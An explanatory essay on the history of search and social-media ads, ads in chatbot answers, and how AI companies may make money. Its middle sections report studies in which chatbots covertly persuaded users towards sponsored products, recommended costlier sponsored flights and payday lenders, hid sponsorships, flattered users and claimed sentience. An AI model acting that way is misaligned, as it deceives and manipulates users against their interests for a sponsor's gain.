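Some early search engines mixed paid and unpaid results. In July 2001 Commercial Alert, a consumer group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate seven companies, including AltaVista, AOL and Microsoft. The FTC (2002) replied the following June, urging search engines to disclose paid placement in a "clear and conspicuous" way and warning of possible legal action, according to ClickZ's *FTC Warns Sites on Paid Listings*. AltaVista, Terra Lycos and AOL said their labels were already adequate, as WilmerHale's *Federal Trade Commission and Trademark Owners Call for Changes* noted.

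Many users did not know they needed labels to tell paid search results from unpaid ones. In a survey published in April 2002, only 39% of internet users had heard that search engines took fees to list some sites more prominently. The Pew Internet Project reported in 2005 that 38% of search engine users knew of the distinction between paid and unpaid results, and that only about one in six could always tell them apart.

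The FTC wrote to search companies again in 2013 because it saw "a decline in compliance", according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Updates Guidance to Search Engine Industry* (2013). Later that year Google replaced the shaded background behind its ads with a small yellow label. In 2016 it turned the label green, the colour of the web addresses next to it.

In an experiment published in 2012, Benjamin Edelman and Duncan Gilchrist changed the label on search ads from "Sponsored links" or "Ads" to "Paid advertisements" for a random group of users, who then clicked on about a quarter fewer ads. If all users responded this way and the price per click stayed the same, a search engine that charges by the click would lose about a quarter of its search ad revenue by using the plainer label. The effect was strongest among people with little education or online experience. Many of those people apparently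 hadn't known they were clicking on ads, though the extra clicks didn't necessarily harm them, since an ad can lead to the right shop.

### More advertisements

In *For What It's Worth*, a post on his blog, Battelle (2007) reprinted the 1998 appendix and complained of an "increasing creep in the number of ads" in Google's results. How many ads a service can show depends on how many users leave because of them, and users can take a long time to do so.

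Pandora, an internet radio service, ran the best-known experiment on this. It divided almost 35 million listeners at random into groups that heard different numbers of ads per hour, and kept them there for 21 months (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2018). The group with the most ads heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. Each additional ad per hour reduced listening by about 2%. Some people stopped using Pandora, while others bought an ad-free subscription. The effect on listening was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found. The app store that tested up to six ads per search for 66 days may therefore have underestimated how much it would lose by showing them.

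Search users can react differently. Navdeep Sahni and Charles Zhang studied an experiment in which a search engine made ads less prominent for a random part of 3.3 million American users. The people who saw more advertising searched more, and they continued to do so after the experiment ended. An ad for a plumber may be what someone searching for a plumber wants, especially if the plumber's website is too new to rank well, whereas a radio ad interrupts the song a listener wants to hear. The experiment compared two moderate levels of advertising, so it can't show that people would welcome a screen full of ads.

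Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a small random group of users. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, asked more than 50,000 users how much money they would want for giving up Facebook for a month. The median was about $32 among people who saw ads and $31 among those in the group shown almost none. This suggests that ads do little to reduce most users' enjoyment of Facebook, although some of the people who disliked ads most may have quit because of them before the survey.

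### Ranking for time spent

A social network can also show more ads by keeping people scrolling longer. But the posts that hold people's attention can differ from the ones they value. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's ranking chose for about 800 users in 2023 with the newest posts from the accounts they followed. Users liked the ranked posts slightly better overall, but those posts contained more anger and hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts Twitter picked.

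Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. On average, they became slightly happier, and they used Facebook less after the experiment ended. Even so, the median user had wanted about $100 to give it up for the four weeks.

Other evidence suggests that the harm from ranking is easy to overstate. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave more than 20,000 Facebook users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent much less time on Facebook over the next three months, but their political views did not become measurably less polarised. Social networks also sometimes accept a drop in use. Mark Zuckerberg said that showing fewer viral videos at the end of 2017 had cut use of Facebook by about 50 million hours a day.

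### Sharing gains, then taking them back

The publisher Tim O'Reilly (2024) argues in *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* that these pressures grow as a market matures. In economics, a rent is income above what a competitive market would allow. In O'Reilly's account, an innovative company first earns "rising tide" rents by creating something new that also benefits its users and suppliers. When growth slows, investors still expect profits to rise, so the company uses its power to take more from them, which O'Reilly calls "robber baron" rents.

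The share of American adults who used the internet rose from about 60% in 2000 to nearly 80% in 2011, then leveled off at 83% in 2013 and 2014. O'Reilly dates the growing dominance of ads on Google to about 2011. His strongest evidence concerns Amazon, where a typical page of search results had 16 ads and four unpaid results. He and his colleagues found that the most-clicked sponsored products were 17% more expensive than the best unpaid ones and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. Shoppers clicked on them anyway because they had learned to trust the top of the page.

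People put a very high value on free services, but that doesn't necessarily count against O'Reilly. In surveys by Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers, the median American in 2017 wanted $17,530 to give up all search engines for a year and $322 to give up social media. The surveys compare having search engines with having none. Someone who would need $17,530 to live without search will put up with a lot of ads before leaving, so a high valuation may even explain how a company with few rivals can take more.

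Facebook doesn't fit O'Reilly's timing well. It showed fewer ads in 2014 and 2015, though it charged advertisers far more for each one. OpenAI doesn't fit well either, because it introduced ads while it had strong competitors and its user numbers were still growing. It needed the money to cover its costs, so a chatbot may face pressure from advertising long before it has a mature market to exploit.

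### Advertisements inside chatbot answers

Users can scroll past the ads on a page of search results. If a chatbot works an ad into its answer, the same model writes both the advice and the ad. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, tested an imitation of ChatGPT on 179 people. Some used a version that recommended products in its answers, with or without a "Sponsored" label, and others used a version without ads. About half of those shown the label did not notice it.

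People who used the stronger of two models with unlabeled ads rated it as more credible and helpful than the ad-free version, partly because some mistook the advertisers' links for references. Many participants called the ads manipulative once they learned about them. One person asked for help with a cover letter for a teaching job and got a letter that praised Canva, a design program. The ratings are rough because each of the six groups had only about 30 people. The chatbot also put an ad in every answer where one could fit, far more often than a company probably would.

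Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured choices instead of opinions. They asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to choose one to keep from a large catalogue, and secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The detection score in the table is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

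| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with a neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| From a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| From a chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| From a chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

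People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting those books first made little difference, and the gap between search and chatbot placement could be due to chance. People chose sponsored books much more often when the chatbot tried to persuade them, and labels did not reliably reduce that effect. So a chatbot that shows an ad next to its answer may influence people no more than a search page does, but one that argues for the sponsor influences them much more.

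The experiment probably exaggerates how far a chatbot could steer an expensive purchase. The books were free, and only about a third of participants preferred the book they had chosen to a dollar. Because the sponsored books were selected at random, people also lost little by following the chatbot's advice. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, and by 1.2 points among those who had used search.

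The best place for an ad depends on whether it has a label. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ad in four positions in 258 chatbot conversations: before the answer, early in it, late in it and after it. People compared the versions in pairs, and each position received a score. The four scores add up to one, so a position with no advantage gets 0.25.

| Position of the ad | Preferred, no label | Preferred, with label | Likely to click, no label | Likely to click, with label |
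|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 | 0.199 | not the highest |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 | 0.325 | 0.369 |

Without a label, readers preferred an ad that blended into the answer, although they said they would be less likely to click on it. With a label, they preferred the ad after the answer and said they would be most likely to click on it there. They disliked ads before the answer in either case. Going by what readers said, placing labelled ads below the answer, as ChatGPT does, is good for both readers and advertisers.

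Survey results differ on whether people will accept ads in chatbots, probably because the questions cover different things. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 65% of 48 participants called ads in a chatbot's responses unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable. The consultancy Forrester polled 409 adults for *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* and concluded that the vast majority would accept some ads in return for free use, depending on how easy the ads were to ignore and whether the answers stayed unbiased.

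### When the sponsor's interest conflicts with the user's

The chatbot in Salvi's experiment was instructed to persuade. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to a hint instead. They told 23 models that the company running the chatbot would like them to favour certain airlines, but left the decision to the model. A user then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one at almost twice the price. They repeated the test 100 times on each model for each kind of user and level of reasoning.

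Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

Wu and colleagues also varied the airline's commission and the user's wealth to find out what moved the models. They described the probability of recommending the sponsored flight as

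*P* = σ(*α* + *β*(*c* − *s*)/*w* + *γrs*)

where *c* is the price of the cheap flight, *s* the price of the sponsored one, *w* the user's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsor is *α*, while *β* measures how much it cares about the user's extra cost and *γ* how much it cares about the company's commission. Most models took some account of the user's cost, but a higher commission had no consistent effect. For Gemini 3 Pro, *β* was 2.57 and *γ* only 0.01. The models seem to have followed the hint without much regard to how much money was at stake, although some already recommended the sponsor so often that they had little room to do it more.

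Some other results are more worrying. When models brought up a sponsored flight the user had not asked about, they concealed the sponsorship about 65% of the time, though they didn't invent facts about the flights. When a user in financial trouble asked for advice, every model in that test except Claude Opus 4.5 recommended a sponsored payday lender at least 60% of the time. Payday loans are short-term loans at very high interest. The models had instructions to mention the lender only when necessary for the user's benefit.

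Telling a model to act only for the customer usually helped, but it made GPT-5.1 recommend the sponsored flight more often. Companies have since released new models, which may behave better or worse. The experiments used only written instructions, but a company could instead train a model to handle sponsors in a particular way.

Users can partly defend themselves by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated part of the study on 12 models and found that such a request, about thirty tokens long, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table makes it hard for the model to leave out the cheaper flight. But people have to suspect a bias before they think of asking, and Salvi's participants rarely suspected one.

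### What OpenAI promises and what outsiders can check

Sam Altman once called ads combined with AI "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". ChatGPT now has ads, and OpenAI says they do not influence the answers, which are optimised for what is most helpful to the user. OpenAI also says it always labels ads, separates them from the answer and keeps them away from sensitive subjects.

Outsiders can check compliance with the visible rules. AI Beat (2026) describes an analysis of the data ChatGPT sends to the browser, showing that each ad arrives as a separate unit in the same stream as the answer's text. Researchers with many test accounts could therefore record the ads automatically and count how many lack a label or appear next to questions about health.

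Checking that ads don't influence answers is harder. Free users can turn ads off, so researchers could ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads and count how often the answers name an advertiser. This would miss any bias built into the model, because it would affect both groups. A better test would follow brands over time. Suppose ChatGPT names a boot company in 20% of answers about boots before the company starts advertising and in 30% afterwards, while its rivals' shares stay the same. That would be suspicious, though more press coverage could also explain the increase.

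Even this test would only catch bias towards named brands. Ines Zelch, a researcher quoted in Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026), says a chatbot could influence people more subtly, over weeks or months, without naming a product. To rule that out, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI rewards in training and which measurements it uses to decide on changes to ChatGPT. For much the same reason, O'Reilly argues that AI companies should have to disclose the figures they use to run their business.

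The rules could also change. OpenAI said in August that it would look for "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. That might just mean letting users ask a shop questions. But if a sponsor's chatbot answers them, the conversation will be more like Salvi's persuasion experiment than an ad below an answer.

### Revenue without ads has its own pressures

A company that sells no advertising can still profit from things that are bad for its users.

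| Source of revenue | The company earns more if | Possible harm | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads | people see or click on more of them | biased advice, needlessly long conversations | each answer costs money to compute |
| Flat subscriptions | people keep paying | flattery, emotional dependence | heavy use raises costs |
| Token fees | customers use more tokens | long answers, unnecessary steps | customers can compare bills |
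| Fees for results | more tasks count as finished | declaring success too early | customers can check the work |

Flattery became a problem in ChatGPT well before ads did. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to praise almost anything users said. OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up ratings. When it replaced GPT-4o that August, many users protested that they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers, which made emotional attachment a reason to subscribe.

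Attachment is also associated with longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of people who had exchanged up to tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was over 50% longer. These are only correlations, and lonely people may be more likely both to talk for a long time and to bring up romance.

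A company that charges a flat subscription wants people to feel that they can't cancel. Netflix had no ads until 2022, but its chief executive, Reed Hastings, said in 2017 that it was competing with sleep, presumably because people who watch a lot are less likely to cancel. A chatbot company with flat subscriptions doesn't want conversations to be as long as possible, because it pays for the computing. It would profit most from subscribers who feel they depend on it but ask it very little.

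Ads give a chatbot company less reason to prolong conversations than they give a social network, because each answer costs money to compute, while another minute of scrolling costs Meta almost nothing. If 13% of answers carry an ad worth 2.5 cents, the average answer earns about a third of a cent. Any answer that costs more than that to compute loses money, unless it helps to keep the user or leads to a more valuable ad.

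Token fees reward long output most directly, because the customer pays for every unnecessary step. Business customers can measure what each finished task costs and switch to another model, which gives sellers a reason to keep their models concise, but an individual who pays by the token for a single project has nothing to compare the bill with.

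## How well the history predicts

OpenAI still spends more than twice what it earns. Defenders of such losses often argue that generative AI companies deserve about a decade to work out how to make money, because search engines and social networks took that long. Whether they did depends on which start and end dates are used.

### How long it took

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First web banners, October 1994 | Google sells clicks, February 2002 | 7 years 4 months |
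| First social network, 1997 | Facebook's ads in the feed on phones, 2012 | about 15 years |
| Google's founding, September 1998 | first profitable year, 2001 | under 3 years |
| Facebook's founding, February 2004 | revenue covers costs, 2009 | about 5 years |
| ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 | subscriptions, February 2023 | 2 months |
| ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 | first ads, February 2026 | 3 years 2 months |
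| OpenAI's founding, December 2015 | first ads, February 2026 | 10 years 2 months |

A decade is about right for whole industries, but Google and Facebook each took much less time. Google (2002) wrote in its managers' biographies that the company had become profitable before Larry Page changed jobs in April 2001, about two and a half years after its founding. OpenAI took ten years to show its first ad, but for the first seven it had no chatbot to put ads in.

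How long an industry took to find its business model also depends on which company gets the credit. GoTo sold clicks from its launch in June 1998, less than four years after the first banner ads. Measuring to Google's version nearly doubles the interval, although Google adopted a method that already worked. For social networks, much of the 15 years after 1997 passed before there were touchscreen phones on which to show ads in a feed.

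If Page's account is right, Google knew early on who would pay and spent its first years learning how to charge them. Asked at Stanford in 2002 whether Google had stumbled into its way of making money, he said the model was remarkably similar to the one the founders had first shown venture capitalists: targeted advertising on Google's own site, plus fees from other companies for search (Stanford eCorner, *How Does Google Actually Make Money?*, 2002). But founders tend to remember their plans as clearer than they were, and Google took its per-click pricing from a competitor.

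OpenAI began selling per-click ads in ChatGPT three years and five months after launching it. Google took the same time from its founding, to within a few weeks. The match is a coincidence, and we can learn little from the dates alone, because Google was already profitable when it started selling these ads and OpenAI is not.

How long OpenAI can keep looking for a business model depends partly on its cash and on whether investors will add more. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, a person familiar with its finances told Fortune, and it expects to use up $45 billion in 2026, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). If all of the $130 billion is available to spend, it would last just under three years at that rate. To keep going for a decade, OpenAI would need investors to keep adding money, and Forlini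 cites a Financial Times report that it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering the amount and the valuation it wanted.

### What people expected of Google and Facebook

In April 2002 the New York Times asked whether Google could create a business model "even remotely as good as its technology". The article, reprinted by Deseret News as *Google's toughest search is for a business model*, quotes Lanny Baker, an analyst at the bank Salomon Smith Barney: "The days of investing in Web sites we love are over." The Times doubted that Google had the scale to win a worthwhile share of search advertising. Analysts much preferred Overture's business model, according to Techdirt's comment on the article, *Can Google Find Itself A Business Model?* (2002).

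Google had begun selling clicks two months earlier and had made a profit the year before, so it already had what the sceptics were asking for. Their mistake was understandable, because Google was a private company and did not publish its accounts until 2004. But it is a reason to be careful with confident statements about OpenAI and other AI companies whose accounts are also private.

The article warned that companies such as Yahoo might stop using Google's search engine once they saw Google as a competitor, and Yahoo did stop in 2004. By then Yahoo's licence brought in less than 3% of Google's revenue, so the loss hardly mattered.

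Others were more optimistic. An article on the business school website Knowledge at Wharton suggested that Google might become one of the internet's long-term successes. The marketing professor David Schmittlein argued that few people use more than one search engine, and that many advertisers prefer one large, effective site to many small ones. He was right on both counts, and his reasons concerned the size of the audience more than how Google charged for ads.

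Facebook faced serious doubts in 2012. Three days before it went public, news broke that General Motors would stop advertising on Facebook because it had decided the ads did little to sell cars. In June, the hedge fund manager Eric Jackson predicted that Facebook would fade within five to eight years, as Yahoo had, because it would not adapt to phones. General Motors resumed advertising on Facebook the following spring, and by the end of 2013 ads on phones brought in more than half of Facebook's advertising revenue.

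The doubters had identified a real problem, since Facebook itself had called its ability to earn money on phones unproven, but they underestimated how fast a company with a billion users could solve it. OpenAI could also quickly increase what it earns from ChatGPT's ads, which bring in very little per user so far. However, Facebook was already making large profits on computers when it started selling ads on phones, and OpenAI has no profitable business to support it while its ads improve.

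### How the early forecasts about AI stand

In 2019 an interviewer asked Sam Altman how OpenAI would make money. "We have no idea how we may one day generate revenue," he replied, adding that OpenAI had made investors a soft promise to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. In *AI Generated Business*, a report for the research group AI Now, Merchant (2024) uses the exchange to argue that OpenAI began without a business model, and that it and its competitors later developed theirs "rapidly, even haphazardly", to pay for computing and reassure investors.

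Two years later, that account is half right. When Merchant wrote, Anthropic expected about $850 million of revenue for 2024, and it has since brought in 20 times as much in a single quarter. It found its customers through familiar methods such as metered fees and subscriptions. OpenAI has also found customers, but it hasn't found a way to cover its costs. Merchant's criticism still applies to OpenAI if a business model has to include a profit.

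OpenAI's own forecasts have a mixed record. Late in 2024 it projected $11.6 billion of revenue for 2025, according to GZERO Media's *Will AI companies ever be profitable?*, and it took in about $13 billion. At the end of November 2026, its revenue run rate was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini summarises.

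In 2024 Altman called advertising a last resort. Publications such as The Business Index, in *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion* (2026), treat the later growth of ChatGPT's ads as a change of mind. Altman was right about the order, because OpenAI sold subscriptions and tokens for years before it sold ads. But companies normally turn to a last resort when everything else has failed, and OpenAI's other revenue was growing quickly when the ads began. In August 2026 OpenAI described advertising more warmly, as "one pillar" of its business.

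OpenAI's advertising targets are the easiest to test. The company told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It will almost certainly miss the 2026 target by a wide margin, because ads will probably bring in less than $1 billion that year. But ad revenue reached a pace of $2 billion to $3 billion a year by December, so OpenAI is several months to a year behind.

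The target for 2027 looks much harder. If ads earn $0.8 billion in 2026, ad revenue has to grow about fourteenfold in a year to reach $11 billion. Google's net advertising revenue, excluding most of what it paid to partner sites, took two years to grow by about that much, from 2001 to 2003, and it started from only $67 million. Battelle calculates that if OpenAI's ad revenue grows as fast as Google's revenue did in its first five years, it will fall $67 billion short of the $100 billion.

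The $100 billion also assumes that OpenAI's products will have 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects $2.5bln in ad revenue this year, $100bln by 2030*. Dividing one by the other gives the revenue that OpenAI needs from each user:

$100 billion ÷ 2.75 billion users ≈ $36 per user per year

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in October and earned about $1.67 per user from ads before the holidays. It would need 2.3 times as many users and almost 22 times as much from each, or about $36 a year. The user growth is easier, since 23% a year for four years would be enough. At June's price of $25 per thousand displays, earning $36 per user would require showing about four ads a day to every user, including subscribers who currently see none.

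Four ads a day is not many for a social network, but a lot of people don't ask ChatGPT four questions a day. OpenAI would therefore need much higher ad prices, far more use of ChatGPT per person, or ads in other places as well as below the answer. It may also add users more slowly from now on, because it wants its staff to focus on short-term revenue instead of expanding its user base, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026).

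### The trouble with learning from winners

Google and Facebook are famous because they succeeded, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose 20 companies attract large audiences without a way to make money. Two find a business model, one after three years and the other after five, and the other 18 run out of cash. Someone who studies only the two survivors will conclude that finding a business model takes about four years, and will miss that most of the companies never found one.

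The early social networks SixDegrees, Friendster, MySpace, Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn all attracted millions of users, but only Facebook and LinkedIn had become large, profitable businesses by 2013. These six are only the ones people remember. Companies that failed early also left fewer records. Google's finances from 1999 are public because it later sold shares and had to publish them, while a search engine that closed in 2000 may have left only a few press releases.

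Studying failures can mislead too. In 2014, John Cannarella and Joshua Spechler of Princeton University treated joining a social network as a disease that people catch and recover from. They fitted their equations to the rise and fall of internet searches for MySpace, and so more or less assumed that Facebook would also collapse. They predicted that Facebook would lose 80% of its peak users between 2015 and 2017. Facebook's data scientists replied with a similar analysis, which predicted that Princeton would have no students by 2021. Facebook had two billion monthly users by the middle of 2017.

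The choice of comparison can settle the answer for generative AI in the same way.

| Comparison | Who paid | What generative AI shares with it | Where it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | advertisers | people type in what they want | an answer costs much more to produce |
| Cloud computing | businesses, by use | metered computing | customers can switch more easily |
| Telephone | subscribers, with extra charges for calls | a monthly fee, with more for heavy use | it works just as well if nobody else has it |
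| Electricity | users, by the meter | it goes into almost every kind of work | models vary in quality, while one kilowatt-hour is like another |

Someone who compares generative AI to search will expect advertisers to pay for it, while someone who compares it to cloud computing will expect businesses to pay. The choice of comparison also affects how much profit to expect. Amazon's cloud business is very profitable. Electricity changed the world, but regulators in many countries limited what electricity companies could earn, and much of the benefit went to the factories and households that used the power.

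It is safer to check whether the causes of past outcomes apply to generative AI than to assume the outcomes will repeat. For example, advertising can pay for a free service only if a user brings in more revenue than they cost to serve. Google met that condition in 2001 and Facebook met it in 2009. Anyone with the revenue and cost figures can check whether ChatGPT meets it, without first deciding how closely ChatGPT resembles Google.

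### Three forecasts of who will pay

People who follow the industry often make three forecasts. One is about free users, one is about total revenue, and one is about which companies keep the profit. They overlap less than they seem to, and all three could turn out to be right.

**Advertising will pay for mass use.** Ben Thompson made this case in 2025 in Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*. He wrote that he and most of his readers would happily pay for AI, but "huge swathes of the consumer space likely won't". A company that uses ads to serve those people keeps them away from its rivals and has more money to invest in its next models. OpenAI claims only that ads help keep the free version available.

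The evidence for the forecast has become stronger since Thompson wrote. Most of ChatGPT's users still don't pay, advertisers have signed up quickly, and the cost of an answer of a given quality keeps falling. If that cost drops far enough, even a few dollars of ad revenue per user each year will cover it. The main reasons for doubt are that ad prices have fallen and some agencies complain of poor results. Battelle adds that Google and Meta already take more than half of all spending on digital ads and will fight to keep it.

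This forecast would be weakened if OpenAI showed several times as many ads as it does now and still earned less from a free user than that user cost to serve. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because OpenAI doesn't publish either amount separately for free users. The forecast could still hold if OpenAI fell short of the $100 billion, because paying for simple answers takes far less ad revenue than that.

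**Businesses will provide most of generative AI's revenue.** Gadjo Sevilla, an analyst at eMarketer, told GZERO Media in late 2024 that "the real money will be in business-to-business AI solutions." Companies can compare the price of a model with what they pay their staff. If an agent does a task for $8.52 that would take a $60-an-hour programmer half a day, the employer saves more than $200, far more than any advertiser would pay to reach that programmer.

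Sevilla's forecast has done well so far. Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue and more than half of OpenAI's. OpenAI told Fortune that the run rate of its business sales doubled in the third quarter. Ads will bring in only about 2% of the $35 billion that, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI has projected for 2026. Sevilla was less accurate about the sellers. He expected companies with many existing customers, like Microsoft and Salesforce, to sell AI easily, but Anthropic started without any and now leads the market.

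OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November, which may be a warning. Insiders blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2 and customers who had not increased their spending, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. If Anthropic's sales grew over the same two months, OpenAI was probably losing business to a rival. If Anthropic's sales were flat too, companies may be reaching the limit of what they want to spend.

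The best test is how existing customers' spending changes when prices fall. Anthropic's established customers have so far responded by spending far more. Their spending can't keep growing that fast, so slower growth wouldn't prove anything. But if they spent less than the year before while tokens kept getting cheaper, it would mean they had run out of work worth paying a model to do.

**Companies with existing profits will bundle AI and leave little for others.** Sevilla's remark about existing customers supports this forecast. He said that for a company like Microsoft, AI features are an extra cost on top of services it already sells. GZERO Media noted that start-ups have no other products to subsidise their models. Thompson adds that businesses would rather use AI close to where they already keep their data than move the data. He also argues that if competition from China turned chips and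 models into cheap commodities, the largest technology companies would gain the most.

Netscape is the obvious precedent. Microsoft began including its own browser with Windows in the 1990s, and by January 1998 Netscape had to give away the browser it used to sell. American courts later found some of Microsoft's methods illegal, but Netscape never recovered. Google can now do something similar by keeping Gemini free of ads and including its best models in subscriptions that people buy for storage. Its new Neon model has been gaining ground since late November, according to OpenRouter figures cited by Forlini. In the same week that OpenAI's slowdown became public, Amazon released a model that anyone can download.

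But bundling has often disappointed, and Thompson himself gives some of the best examples. Microsoft's search engine gained little market share from adding a chatbot, and start-ups such as Cursor overtook Microsoft's coding assistant. Each extra copy of a browser also cost Microsoft almost nothing, whereas every answer from a bundled model uses computing power. Giving the strongest models away to a billion people would be a noticeable expense even for Google.

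Investors are betting against this forecast, at least in Anthropic's case. On December 4, 2026, its shares traded 45% above the price at which it had sold them in November. Anthropic has covered all its costs, including research, for one quarter so far. Investors would have good reason to be confident if it did so for several years while Google and Microsoft offered comparable models at no extra charge.
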